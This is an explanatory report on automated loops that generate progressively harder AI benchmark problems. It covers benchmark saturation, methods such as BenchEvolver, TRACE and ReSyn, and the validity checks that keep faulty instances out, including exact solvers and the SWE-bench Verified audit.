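# Generator, solver and critic loops that make test problems harder as models solve them

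## What the loop is and why it is used

Researchers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are sets of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. People have usually written these problems once and not changed them. In the last few years, several research groups have instead used software that writes problems in a cycle. One component writes a problem, an AI model attempts it, another component checks the attempt, and if the model succeeded, the next problem is harder.

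Suppose a language model must schedule four one-hour appointments, A, B, C and D, in a clinic's only room, which is open from 9:00 to 13:00. A must come before C, and B cannot start before 11:00. The model proposes A at 9:00, C at 10:00, B at 11:00 and D at 12:00. A short program confirms that no appointments overlap and that both conditions hold, so the attempt passes. The generator then adds a condition that D must also come before C. The old timetable now fails, and the number of valid orders falls from six to four, out of 24 possible. The loop can keep adding conditions until the model starts to fail, but each new condition needs a check that a valid timetable still exists. If the next condition were that C must start before 11:00, no timetable would be valid, and we could learn nothing about the model from its failure.

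### Roles and terms

The *generator* writes problems, and the *solver* is the model whose attempts guide the cycle. The *critic* decides whether an attempt is correct, and often also whether the problem itself is sound. Names vary between papers. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a loop that writes planning problems, calls the three Generator, Responder and Critic. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) splits the generator into a "designer" language model, which picks settings such as the size of a grid, and a conventional program, which turns those settings into problems with known answers. The paper calls its solver the "target model".

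An *instance* is one problem together with the procedure that checks an answer to it. The definition includes the procedure because many problems have more than one right answer. The first clinic problem has six, and an answer key listing only one would reject the other five. *ReSyn* (2026) makes the same argument for pairing each question with a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects any proposed solution. An instance is *verifiable* if such a procedure exists. Sorting is about the simplest case, and *RLVE* (2025), a system for training models, uses it as an illustration. Two short programs can supply as many instances as needed: one generates a random list, which gets longer as a whole-number difficulty level rises, and the other checks whether the model's output is in order.

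Critics vary widely in reliability. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses exact solvers, conventional programs that compute the true answer to a combinatorial problem or prove that it has none. Zhao and colleagues attach a checklist to each planning problem and leave part of the checking to a prompted language model, which can handle messier tasks but can also be wrong.

The *pass rate* is the share of attempts that the critic accepts, on one instance or a set of instances. *BenchEvolver* (2026), a loop that makes programming problems harder, gives each solver several attempts at an instance, counts an attempt as a success only if the program passes every hidden test, and averages the results over solvers and attempts. Difficulty measured this way depends on which models are used as solvers. The measure is also coarse, since with two solvers and four attempts each, an instance's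 pass rate can only change in steps of 12.5 percentage points.

### Saturation

People build these loops because tests saturate, meaning that leading models score so high that a test no longer separates them. *BenchEvolver* reports that the strongest current models average above 90% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive-programming problems, and above 99% on its easy problems. Tests can saturate quickly. GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks from 2018, lasted less than a year, according to *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index on evaluations "intended to be challenging for years" that are "saturated in months".

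Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common this is. They took 60 text-only benchmarks and looked at the scores of the top five models on each. Their index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of that difference.

A tie gives S = 1. The paper defines a benchmark as highly saturated when S is 0.7 or more, which corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, including 14 with S of 0.9 or more.

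The "nearly half" figure is less certain than it looks because it depends on one modelling choice. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues compute the standard error as if a test of *n* problems had only √*n*. For a test of 400 problems on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, their formula gives an index of about 0.84, well inside the saturated range. With all 400 problems counted, the index would be about 0.03. In their own sensitivity check, switching to the full *n* hardly changes the order of the benchmarks (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of them stay in the same saturation band, so the ranking is more reliable than the count of saturated benchmarks.

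The index also measures only whether the leading models are tied, which can happen at 40% as well as at 95%. Akhtar and colleagues call a tie well below the ceiling "stagnation", and concede that it is hard to tell apart from a tie near the ceiling in practice. It is still worth trying to tell them apart before deciding to build a loop, because harder problems help when every leading model scores 95%, but more problems or less ambiguous ones may help more if they are all stuck at 40%.

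Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, but this comparison is shaky because the groups differed in age overall. Hiding the test data made no detectable difference to saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, and a sample that small could hide a substantial effect, so this is weak evidence against private test sets, although it has been read that way. Age and size were the most consistent predictors, with older and smaller tests more saturated. Part of the size effect comes from the saturation index itself, which uses the number of problems to calculate the standard error. Fully synthetic benchmarks, the kind a loop produces, showed low saturation, but they are also recent, which may explain the result.

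When a valid test is saturated, meaning that every leading model passes it, the models can do the task. But the test no longer shows which model is better, so somebody has to write a new one. Writing tests by hand is slow and expensive. A machine can generate problems at random settings, but this is wasteful because, as Dsouza and colleagues point out, many of those settings produce problems that are trivial or unsolvable. The loop instead uses the solver's results to choose which settings the generator tries next. When Pati and colleagues reran their generator at harder settings and kept instances that at least one frontier model failed, the range of frontier scores fell from 72.6–87.6% to 18.5–66.9%. Some of that drop comes from the filter, which removes every problem that all the models can solve.

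### What the loop is not

A method is this kind of loop if software writes new test problems and a model's results determine how hard the next ones will be. Four common methods resemble it but lack at least one of these features.

LiveBench and MathArena add new questions over time from sources such as newly released mathematics competitions, which keeps the questions out of older training data. But the supply and difficulty of these questions depend on what people write, whereas Pati and colleagues build each new release from their own stock of problem types.

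Computerized adaptive testing, long used on human examinees, also responds to results, but it selects questions from a fixed bank instead of writing new ones. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to a bank of medical questions. The procedure starts with a random question, updates an estimate of the model's ability after each answer, and then picks the unused question that will improve the estimate most. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) does something similar with existing benchmark questions. Both use far fewer questions than a full test, but neither can provide a harder test for a model that can answer every question in the bank. Their advantage over the loop is that the bank's questions come with difficulty estimates from earlier test-takers, which newly written questions lack.

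Many programs generate harder problems on request without using any solver's results. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, offer more than 100 such generators with adjustable complexity. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts planning problems into four levels by the number of objects in them, but this number is only a loose guide to difficulty. At the second level, which has 11 to 20 objects, the median plan has 39 steps, and the middle half of the plans ranges from about 21 steps to 91. *ArgGYM* (2026), a generator of argumentation problems, describes its fifteen settings as "increasing structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty". Turning such a generator into a loop only requires a rule that adjusts the difficulty based on the solver's results. *Reasoning Core* (2026) has a single numerical "difficulty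 knob" that its designers intend for this kind of use.

Having people write questions to fool a model is the method most similar to the loop, and the idea for the loop came from it. In both, the model's failures guide the writing of new questions, but human writers are slower and cost more.

### History

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to beat a model at natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. A worker saw a passage and a target label and wrote a sentence to fit, trying again until the model got it wrong or the tries ran out. Other people checked the sentences that fooled the model. After each of three rounds, the researchers trained a stronger model on the results, which the workers tried to beat in the next round. The share of examples confirmed as model errors fell from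 18.3% in the first round to 8.6% in the third, while the average number of tries rose from 3.4 to 6.4. Nie and colleagues proposed both figures as measures of the model, and Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench, an open platform for such contests on four language tasks, around the same idea.

The automatic half came from reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn by trial and error. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) generated obstacle courses alongside the walking agents that crossed them. If an adversary that designs mazes is rewarded whenever an agent fails, it will build mazes with no way to the goal. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) addressed this problem by adding a second agent and setting the adversary's reward to the second agent's score minus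 the first's. An impossible maze then gives the adversary no reward, because both agents score the same on it. Dsouza and colleagues explicitly extend this line of work from training agents to designing benchmarks.

Two systems from 2024 used language models as the generator. In one of them, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues' *AutoBencher* (2024), GPT-4 proposed topics, wrote about 50 questions on each, and saw how accurately another model answered them before proposing more topics. If that model scored 90% on events of the Second World War and 70% on the history of science, GPT-4 would tend to propose topics closer to the history of science. GPT-4 could consult Wikipedia articles or run Python code while writing, so it could set questions it could not answer without these tools, which the tested model did not have. A run cost about $15, and human checkers found errors in 5% of the questions. *AutoBencher*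 has a generator, a solver and a critic, but it searches over topics and does not make individual problems harder.

*Benchmark Self-Evolving* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite existing questions in six ways, such as adding reasoning steps or irrelevant detail, and a second GPT-4 prompt to verify the answers. The researchers kept only original questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly, so its score on the grade-school mathematics originals was 100%. Its score fell to 85% when the rewriting produced alternative or more complex questions. The method had a generator and a critic but no loop, because the tested models' results were never used to guide the rewriting.

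### Two uses that need different designs

Some groups run the loop to build a fixed test set that they can give to every model. Pati and colleagues call their released dataset "a finite slice of this loop", and their main release has 329 instances. *BenchEvolver* produced LiveCodeBench-Plus, a set of 91 problems, of which 64 came from the loop and 27 were hard original problems. Eight models score between 27.5% and 62.6% on it.

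A loop can also measure one model continuously, by how far the difficulty rises before the model fails. In the experiments of Dsouza and colleagues, the user chooses a target pass rate, such as 50%, and the designer adjusts the settings until the solver's pass rate is close to it. A weak model and a strong one would both end up at about 50%, so the difference between them would show in the settings needed to reach that rate, not in the rate itself.

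The main danger for a finished test set is that its instances fit the solver used to build it too closely. The first round of Adversarial NLI is an extreme case. The model that workers had been fooling scored 0% on the resulting test, by design, while a different model with the same task training scored 47.6%. A builder who wants to rank models should therefore guide the loop with the pooled results of several solvers, called a solver panel, and report scores for held-out models that were not used in the loop.

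A running measurement can work with one solver, but it needs a difficulty scale that means the same thing for every model. Each model is tested on different instances, and *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient evaluation methods, warns that different test paths complicate direct comparison even when all the questions come from one fixed bank. Freshly written instances make comparison harder still, so some problems, called anchor instances, have to recur unchanged to put the scores on a shared scale. A finished test set that is reissued every few months, as *BenchEvolver* proposes with its "living benchmarks", also needs anchors, because without them a lower score on the new version could mean either a weaker model or a harder test.

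## Generating harder instances

The clinic timetable became harder because the generator added a condition. A generator can also increase a number, such as the problem's size, change the method needed to solve it, lengthen the sequence of actions an agent must carry out, or reword the problem without changing it. Some of these changes need more new checking than others. For example, a larger timetable can use the old critic, but a problem with a new solution needs new tests.

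### Increasing size and other parameters

If a program generates the instances, the easiest way to make them harder is to change its settings. Pati and colleagues favour combinatorial problems partly because they get harder continuously as they grow, and because one missed constraint makes an answer wrong. In *Reasoning Core*, a single difficulty number controls several settings, such as proof depth, the number of variables and plan length. If a setting must be a whole number, the program rounds up or down at random so that difficulty rises smoothly on average. For example, 2.3 becomes 2 about 70% of the time and 3 otherwise.

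*Agentick* (2026), a set of 37 tasks for agents, also scales several settings together, including grid size, the number of objects and the number of steps needed. Average success for four quite different agents fell from 54.8% on the easy level to 33.4% and 21.5% on the next two levels and 17.3% on the expert level. Each agent did worse at each harder level, though an average over 37 tasks could hide a few tasks where a higher level is easier than the one below it.

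*GRADS* (2026), a generator of agent tasks, compares several structural features of 335 tasks with one agent's scores on them. The depth of the reasoning behind a task was the best predictor of score overall, with a rank correlation of −0.45, but within each subject area it explained only about 20–30% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because the agent attempted each task only once, but depth is clearly an imperfect measure of difficulty.

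More complicated input can make a problem easier. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A2RBench*, had language models write puzzles in which the solver infers a hidden rule from examples, and then produced up to nine new sets of inputs for each rule. Accuracy was 54.8%, nearly three times the baseline, on the set whose inputs scored highest for complexity. They argue that highly structured inputs leave fewer rules that fit the examples. But the inputs may instead have been simple, because this set was the first of three meant to cover edge cases such as empty structures, which can be easy. Their high complexity score may be misleading, since it is a compression ratio, which is unreliable for very short inputs.

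A high setting also does not guarantee that a random instance contains the intended difficulty. *ArgGYM* therefore generates candidates one after another and keeps only those in which a program finds the intended reasoning pattern.

### Testing that a difficulty control works

Asking a language model for a hard question does not reliably produce one. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini for questions at ten levels of difficulty and compared the requested level with the error rates of a group of models. On questions modelled on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the rank correlation was 0.021. When GPT-4o mini rated the difficulty of the questions it had written, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.089 with the error rates. The correlation rose to 0.415 when the researchers had the model attempt each question several times and counted how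 often its answer disagreed with the key. GPT-4o mini is weak by current standards and newer models may judge difficulty better, but attempts are still more direct evidence of difficulty than ratings.

*ReSyn* turns this into a pass-or-fail test. A language model writes small programs, each of which generates and checks one type of problem at five difficulty levels. In one type, the solver must find the path with the smallest sum through a square grid of numbers, moving only right or down from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. The grid's side length is the difficulty level plus two, so the number of possible paths rises from 6 at level 1 to 924 at level 5.

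For each program, the pipeline samples instances at every level, has a model attempt them and calculates the solve rate per level. It keeps the program only if the solve rate falls significantly as the level rises, using a one-sided Wald test at the 5% level. This test asks whether a downward slope is too steep to be a likely result of chance. If the test uses just the five solve rates, the correlation between level and solve rate has to be below about −0.81. Three invented controls show how this works:

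| Solve rate at levels 1 to 5 (%) | Correlation with level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 85, 70, 60, 45 | −0.99 | keep |
| 80, 90, 60, 50, 40 | −0.91 | keep |
| 60, 90, 55, 70, 50 | −0.40 | discard |

The second control passes even though level 2 is easier than level 1. That is good enough for a collection of easy and hard problems, but a loop that moves up one level at a time could go wrong between those two levels, so its builder should also compare neighbouring levels.

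About 800 programs entered the *ReSyn* pipeline, and 418 survived this test and the reviews by a language model. The test removes programs whose problems the model always solves or always fails, because the solve rate then doesn't fall as the level rises. This may be too strict for a benchmark. A difficulty control that has no effect between levels 1 and 5 may work well at level 10, so a wider range is worth trying before rejecting a program. The result also applies only to the model that attempted the problems, which in *ReSyn* was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that also wrote the programs. A builder who changes the solver should run the test again.

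### Adding constraints

A new constraint removes some of the valid answers, so a guess or a stock answer is less likely to pass. But it also gives the solver information, which can make the instance easier. In the clinic example, four orders remain once D must come before C. If the generator then fixed A at 9:00 and B at 12:00, only one order would remain, and the solver could find it immediately because D and C would have to fill the two free hours in that order.

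Constraints can also contradict each other or have no effect. *MindLoom* (2026) makes questions harder by merging new reasoning patterns into them. It instructs a language model that new conditions must not conflict with the old ones and that the solution must explicitly use every condition added. The model can also reject a pattern that does not fit the question. These are only instructions, so a program is a safer check wherever the problem allows one. For the clinic, a few lines of code can count how many orders remain valid after a constraint is added. A count of zero reveals a contradiction, and an unchanged count means that the new constraint had no effect.

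### Changing the required solution

Making a problem larger or adding constraints often doesn't change the method needed to solve it. A model that can write and run code may solve a 50-by-50 grid as easily as a 3-by-3 one, because the same short program handles both. To make such a problem harder, the generator has to change it so that the program no longer solves it.

This is the idea behind *BenchEvolver*. Many generators write a new problem statement first and then look for a solution. The statement may turn out to be ambiguous or to have no correct solution, and a model that checks its own statement can easily overlook this. *BenchEvolver* starts from the solution instead:

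1. The generator receives an existing problem, a program that solves it, and a record of earlier attempts and of the errors that solvers made. It changes the program so that it computes something harder.
2. It explains the new idea and why the old algorithm no longer suffices. The prompt requires a single "dominant algorithmic lift", such as a faster type of algorithm, a richer data structure or a new mathematical formulation. Longer statements, awkward formats and obscure edge cases do not count.
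3. It writes a statement to fit the new program. For programming-contest problems, the statement must not hint at the algorithm, and it must give limits for every input and a rule for breaking ties.
4. It writes test inputs, and the new program runs on them to produce the expected outputs.
5. If the instance passes the validity checks, a solver panel attempts it. *BenchEvolver* accepts it only if the panel's results put it at least one difficulty level above the original seed and no lower than the version it came from. The accepted version is then the starting point for the next change.

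One seed, called Copy Arrays, gives a list of numbers and asks how many other lists have the same differences between neighbours, with each entry inside given limits. Every valid copy adds one fixed number *d* to each entry of the original list. Each entry's limits allow a range of values for *d*, so the solver only has to find where the ranges overlap. The generator replaced the differences with XOR, an operation that compares two numbers in binary and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ. The allowed values can now have gaps between them. For instance, *x* XOR 2 lies between 1 and 2 when *x* is 0 or 3, but not when it is 1 or 2. The solver therefore has to work through the binary digits instead of overlapping ranges. According to the project page of *BenchEvolver*, all eight attempts at the seed passed, but only four of eight passed on the new version.

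The method also works for scientific code. One seed problem from SciCode, a benchmark of research programming, is to simulate a swinging pendulum. Given the starting position, speed and physical constants, the program calculates the motion step by step with the Runge–Kutta method, a standard way to solve differential equations numerically. The evolved version reverses the task, so the program has to estimate the unknown starting state and constants from a few observations of a motion. It guesses the unknowns, simulates the motion, changes each unknown slightly to see how the simulated motion changes, uses these changes to calculate a better guess, and repeats. The old program still does the simulation, but it cannot find the unknowns by itself. The problem statement names the fitting method (damped Gauss–Newton), so the difficulty lies in writing a larger piece of numerical code correctly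 rather than in discovering the approach.

The expected outputs come from the new program, so a bug in that program makes the answer key wrong. The method therefore depends on the independent checks described in the next section.

#### The evidence for working from the solution

*BenchEvolver* compares its full method with two reduced versions on 65 seed problems from LiveCodeBench. One writes the problem statement first, and the other has no memory of earlier attempts. A seed counts as evolved if the loop accepted at least one harder version of it. Validity is the share of accepted problems that another model, Claude Opus 4.7, later judged sound.

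| Generator | Method | Seeds evolved (of 65) | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | full | 45 | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | without memory | 37 | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | statement first | 29 | 79.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | full | 48 | 89.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | full | 36 | 93.4% |

The evidence for starting from the solution is fairly strong, because a gap of 45 to 29 would be unlikely to arise by chance with 65 seeds, and validity also improved. Chance could explain the gap of 45 to 37 for memory, although validity improved there too. The choice of generator mattered about as much as memory, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full method evolved slightly fewer seeds than GPT-5.4-mini did without memory.

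Failure by a few models is a narrow measure of difficulty, so *BenchEvolver* also had six experts in competitive programming review 207 evolved problems and the 72 seeds behind them. They saw problems in small groups, without knowing which was the seed or which model had written the others. On five-point scales, the average rating rose from 1.83 to 3.21 for difficulty, from 2.21 to 3.10 for novelty, and from 4.45 to 4.83 for clarity. The median estimated difficulty rating on the scale used by the contest site Codeforces rose from 1125 to 2100.

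This is the best evidence that the problems became harder in a way that people recognise, rather than just exploiting the quirks of certain models. The clarity scores also make it less likely that confusing statements caused the failures, though a clearly written problem can still have a wrong answer key. The blinding was probably imperfect too, since experts who see versions of a problem side by side can often guess which is the simple original.

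### Extending an agent's recorded path

Many agent tasks have no solution program to change. For example, the questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, require browsing the web, reading files and using other tools. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks* that simple changes to such tasks work badly. Booking three flights instead of one mostly adds repetition, and changing a keyword in a search can leave a question with no answer. Their method, TRACE, has an agent explore outwards from an existing task and write the new question only after it has found an answer.

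In TRACE, one agent studies the seed task, identifies where a solver is likely to struggle, and drafts several proposals for making the task harder. A second agent follows the original solution, then branches off to carry out one or more of the proposals, recording each action and its result. After reaching a definite answer, it writes a question that fits the path. A third agent repeats each recorded tool call to check that the result is the same, and reviews the overall reasoning. Finally, a separate model tries the question without seeing the path. If this model solves it reliably, TRACE rejects the question or sends it back.

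Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the name of Taylor Swift's debut album. The agent looks up the music video for one of the album's songs, finds the actor who plays the male lead, and learns that he appeared in a television series and also made records. The new question asks for the title of his debut album, identifying him only by the video and the year the series began. The solver has to work out which links to follow to reach the answer, whereas the agent reached it by following links one at a time.

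One experiment ran two rounds of TRACE on GAIA and tested four models from 2025. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Original GAIA | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 45.5 | 26.0 | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 41.8 | 24.7 | 18.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 29.1 | 15.1 | 13.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 25.5 | 19.2 | 17.4 |
| Average | 35.5 | 21.2 | 16.7 |

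The first round clearly produced a harder set, but the evidence that the second did is weaker. The average score fell by less than five points in the second round, which could be chance with so few questions. The percentages match sets of 73 and 69 questions, although the paper's text gives 123 and 73. Results for the hardest of GAIA's three levels are too noisy to use. GPT-5-mini's score there rose from 19.2% to 37.5% in the second round, but 37.5% is only three correct answers out of eight.

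Part of the fall comes from the final filter, which removed 42 questions in each round because the separate model could solve them. Some may come from faulty questions, since nobody reviewed the whole set by hand. Results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, are less noisy because the researchers averaged ten runs. Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 90.3% after two rounds and 71.7% after four, while its answers grew from about 19,000 tokens (word fragments) to 27,000.

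TRACE can also change which skill a question tests. One GAIA question asks for the volume of a fish bag, which is given in a student paper. After two rounds, it asked how much fish someone could carry in metal containers of the best possible shape, which takes calculus and probably some code. Guo and colleagues welcome such changes as a source of variety, but the changes are a problem for a benchmark that should measure the same skills as before. The share of questions involving images or other media fell from 17.1% to 4.8% after one round, so a lower score on the new set partly reflects a different mix of skills. A benchmark builder can limit this shift by labelling each question with the skills it needs and keeping the proportions steady.

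### Rewriting only the statement

The easiest way to make an instance harder is to reword its text without changing the underlying problem, the answer or the tests. A program that solves the original also solves the new version, so the critic needs no changes.

Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, tried this on 12 pairs of programming problems. One problem in each pair is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves it quickly at every size, and the other has a fast algorithm. For example, it is easy to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no linked points match, but the same question for three colours is NP-complete. The generator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reworded each problem statement for up to ten rounds, stopping early if all four solver models failed. It could choose from eleven strategies, such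 as moving the problem to a new setting, giving limits indirectly, adding true but irrelevant conditions, or making a hard problem look as if it had an easy shortcut.

The researchers then tested twelve other models on the original statements and the final versions. Average accuracy fell from 61.4% to 41.9% on the NP-complete problems, and from 86.0% to 56.4% on their easier counterparts. Because the changes did not alter the mathematics, these large drops suggest that part of a model's score on a textbook problem comes from recognising it.

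The models may also have failed for reasons other than not recognising the problem. The reworded statements average 378 words and describe the input format less directly. Of the crashes in the models' programs, 46.5% came from malformed or truncated code and 27.1% from misreading the input. Misreading a format is a real mistake, but it is weak evidence of whether a model can choose the right algorithm.

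Rewriting can also change a problem's meaning by accident. Three reviewers found that 20 of 480 sampled statements (4.2%) no longer matched the original problem. The researchers removed those 20, but at the same rate, about 70 of the unchecked statements would also not match.

There is also a limit to how much harder rewording can make a problem. Once the problem is fully disguised, the only difficulty left is solving it. The system of Sayeedi and colleagues then stops rewording and searches for test inputs that break the solvers' programs. Rewording is therefore a good way to measure how much a score depends on familiar wording, but a poor fit for a loop that has to keep raising the difficulty.

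### Keeping the instances varied

A loop that keeps the problems the solver fails tends to produce many similar ones. If the solver fails a problem after the generator replaces addition with XOR, the generator can make the same change to fifty other problems, and the finished test will mostly measure skill with XOR.

*BenchEvolver* uses two memories against this. The local memory records a single seed's accepted changes, failed attempts, pass rates and typical solver errors, so the generator can avoid repeating a failed idea. The global memory covers all seeds and gives the generator up to 50 ideas that have already succeeded, along with an instruction to produce something clearly different. It is also used in deciding which problems to accept. If a type of change has already worked elsewhere, a new problem of that type needs a larger gain in difficulty to be accepted.

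The expert reviewers found 30 categories of algorithm in the evolved problems, against 19 in the seeds. However, there were almost three times as many evolved problems as seeds, and a larger set usually covers more categories. Stronger evidence of added variety is that 95.6% of the seeds' lineages gained at least one category that the seed lacked. The comparison without memory measured yield and validity but not variety, so it is unknown how much of this gain is due to memory.

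Variety is worth measuring directly, and there are at least two ways to do it without experts. *ReSyn* has a language model describe the reasoning in each problem, groups similar descriptions into clusters, and calculates the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of problems in cluster *i*. A set of 1,000 problems in four equal clusters has an entropy of 2 bits, and one in which every problem is different has about 10. The result depends heavily on how similar two descriptions must be to share a cluster, so comparisons only make sense at the same threshold.

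Yuan and colleagues compare questions by their results rather than their text. They record which models answer each question correctly, then count the models that pass one question but fail the other. If the same models pass both, the two questions probably test much the same thing, even if they look different. This measure can mislead in a loop that makes problems harder, because problems that nearly every model fails have nearly identical results. The measured variety will therefore fall as difficulty rises, even if the problems have little in common.

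### Writing problems that the generator cannot solve

*BenchEvolver* provides evidence that a generator can write problems it cannot solve itself. Each generator's own pass rate dropped clearly on the problems it had evolved. This matters most for testing the strongest model, since there is no stronger model to write its problems.

This is possible because the generator's task differs from the solver's. In the pendulum example, the test writer can choose the physical constants, simulate the motion and then hide the constants. That takes one simulation, while the solver has to search for the constants. Likewise, an agent in TRACE follows links wherever they lead, while the solver has to find the way to one particular place. *ReSyn* relies on a related difference. A language model can write a short program that finds the path with the lowest total weight through any grid, although it might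 easily make a mistake working through a large grid without running code.

The generator in *BenchEvolver* also has practical advantages. It gets up to ten rounds per seed, can repair faulty drafts, and is told which earlier problems the solvers failed. The drop in its pass rate therefore shows that it cannot reliably solve its own problems from the statement alone, not that it can never solve them. Even on the XOR problem, half of the attempts succeeded.

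Building from the answer does not remove the generator's limits either. The generator must still produce a correct program or path, and it cannot base a problem on an algorithm it has not learned. Ma and colleagues saw this kind of limit when their generators wrote puzzles on lines, flat grids and three-dimensional blocks. Solvers did worse on the flat grids than on the blocks, although the blocks should have been harder. The generators had apparently simplified the rules to handle the third dimension. In the puzzles written by o4-mini, conditions were nested an average of 2.33 levels deep for flat grids but only 1.40 for blocks. A generator near its limit can thus make a problem harder in one respect and easier in another, and the only way to find out which change mattered more is to test solvers on the problem.

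## Checking that an instance is valid

Solvers' attempts show how hard a problem is only if the problem is valid. A solver also fails when the problem has no solution, the statement omits a condition, or the answer key is wrong, and the pass rate alone does not distinguish these failures from real difficulty. A loop that keeps the problems its solver fails will therefore keep faulty ones too.

### Why faulty instances collect among the failures

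Suppose that 5% of 1,000 new instances are faulty and that no solver can pass a faulty one. All 50 faulty instances fail. If the solver passes 90% of the 950 sound instances, it fails the other 95, so faulty instances make up 50 of the 145 failures, or 34%. In general, if *q* is the share of faulty instances and *p* is the pass rate on sound ones,

share of faulty instances among failures = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − p)).

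| Pass rate on sound instances | 1% faulty | 5% faulty | 10% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 90% | 9% | 34% | 53% |
| 99% | 50% | 84% | 92% |

Faulty instances cause a larger share of failures as models improve, because a better solver makes fewer mistakes of its own but still fails every faulty instance. Making the sound instances harder helps by lowering *p* again, but more complicated instances also have more places for an error, so *q* may rise too.

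The formula assumes one attempt per instance. Some loops keep only instances that the solver fails on every one of several attempts, which raises the faulty share. With 5% faulty instances and a 50% pass rate, keeping instances after a single failed attempt gives a faulty share of 10%. If the loop requires four failures out of four, and the attempts are independent, only one sound instance in 16 is kept and the faulty share rises to 46%. In practice, attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the true share is between 10% and 46%.

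The formula also assumes that the solver never passes a faulty instance, but it can, for example by guessing the intended reading of an ambiguous statement. If the solver passes faulty instances with probability *f*, then *q*(1 − *f*) replaces *q* in the numerator and in the first term of the denominator. Tests that are too lenient accept wrong answers. A loop that keeps the instances a solver fails usually discards those with lenient tests as too easy, but any that remain will inflate scores.

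### A real case: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a report of a bug or a missing feature, changes the code, and passes if hidden tests succeed. No loop produced these problems. They were carefully selected in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, and each candidate was reviewed independently by three experts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of the 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

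The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of the flawed problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the original fix that a correct solution need not share. For example, one problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so most correct solutions crash on import. In another 26, the tests were too wide because they checked for behaviour not specified in the description. One of these problems came from a code change that fixed three separate bugs, and its tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

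These 82 problems make up 59% of the ones o3 struggled with and 16% of the whole benchmark. The 16% is a minimum, since OpenAI did not report auditing the other 362 problems. A model that can't pass flawed problems could therefore score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement was probably not real.

Some models did pass flawed problems, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests need a parameter that the description doesn't require, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. A pass on an unfair instance can therefore indicate that the solution was in the training data. A newly generated instance is less exposed to this problem, at least until it is published.

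### Exact solvers

The strongest check is to run an exact solver on each instance. Pati and colleagues encode each combinatorial problem formally, solve it this way before releasing it, and use the solver's result as the answer key. If the solver reaches no result within an hour, they drop the instance. This protects the answer key, but it also excludes any problem that the solver can't finish in that time.

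To check a model's answer, the critic adds the submitted values to the original problem as fixed constraints and runs the exact solver again. In the clinic example from the start of this report, it would fix A at 9:00, C at 10:00 and so on, then check whether the rules still hold. It never compares the answer with a stored timetable, so any valid timetable passes.

The check is also much stricter than asking whether a solution exists. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working without tools, answered that question correctly on 72.0% of the instances in the main release, but the critic accepted only 18.5% of its answers. In most of the rejected answers, the model was right that a solution existed but gave one that broke a rule.

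The critic is weaker when a model answers "no solution". The model doesn't have to give a proof, so the critic can only compare the answer with the exact solver's result, and a lucky guess passes. A model that always answered "no solution" would score 30.7% on the main release. Reporting accuracy separately for solvable and unsolvable instances would expose this strategy.

An exact solver guarantees the answer only for the formal encoding of a problem, but the model reads an English version. If the English omits a constraint, the answer key is for a different problem from the one the model was given. Pati and colleagues generate the English from templates, so such an error would affect every instance of a type. It would also be fairly easy to find, because a person could read one prompt for each of the 39 types.

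The software can also have bugs. One of their tools for graph problems has a filter that keeps one standard version of each graph and skips copies that differ only in how the points are numbered. The filter wrongly rejected valid graphs in non-standard form, so the researchers had to bypass it. An answer also fails if checking it takes more than 60 seconds. This should seldom matter, because checking a complete answer is usually much faster than finding one, but a builder should count timeouts separately from wrong answers.

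### Independent witnesses

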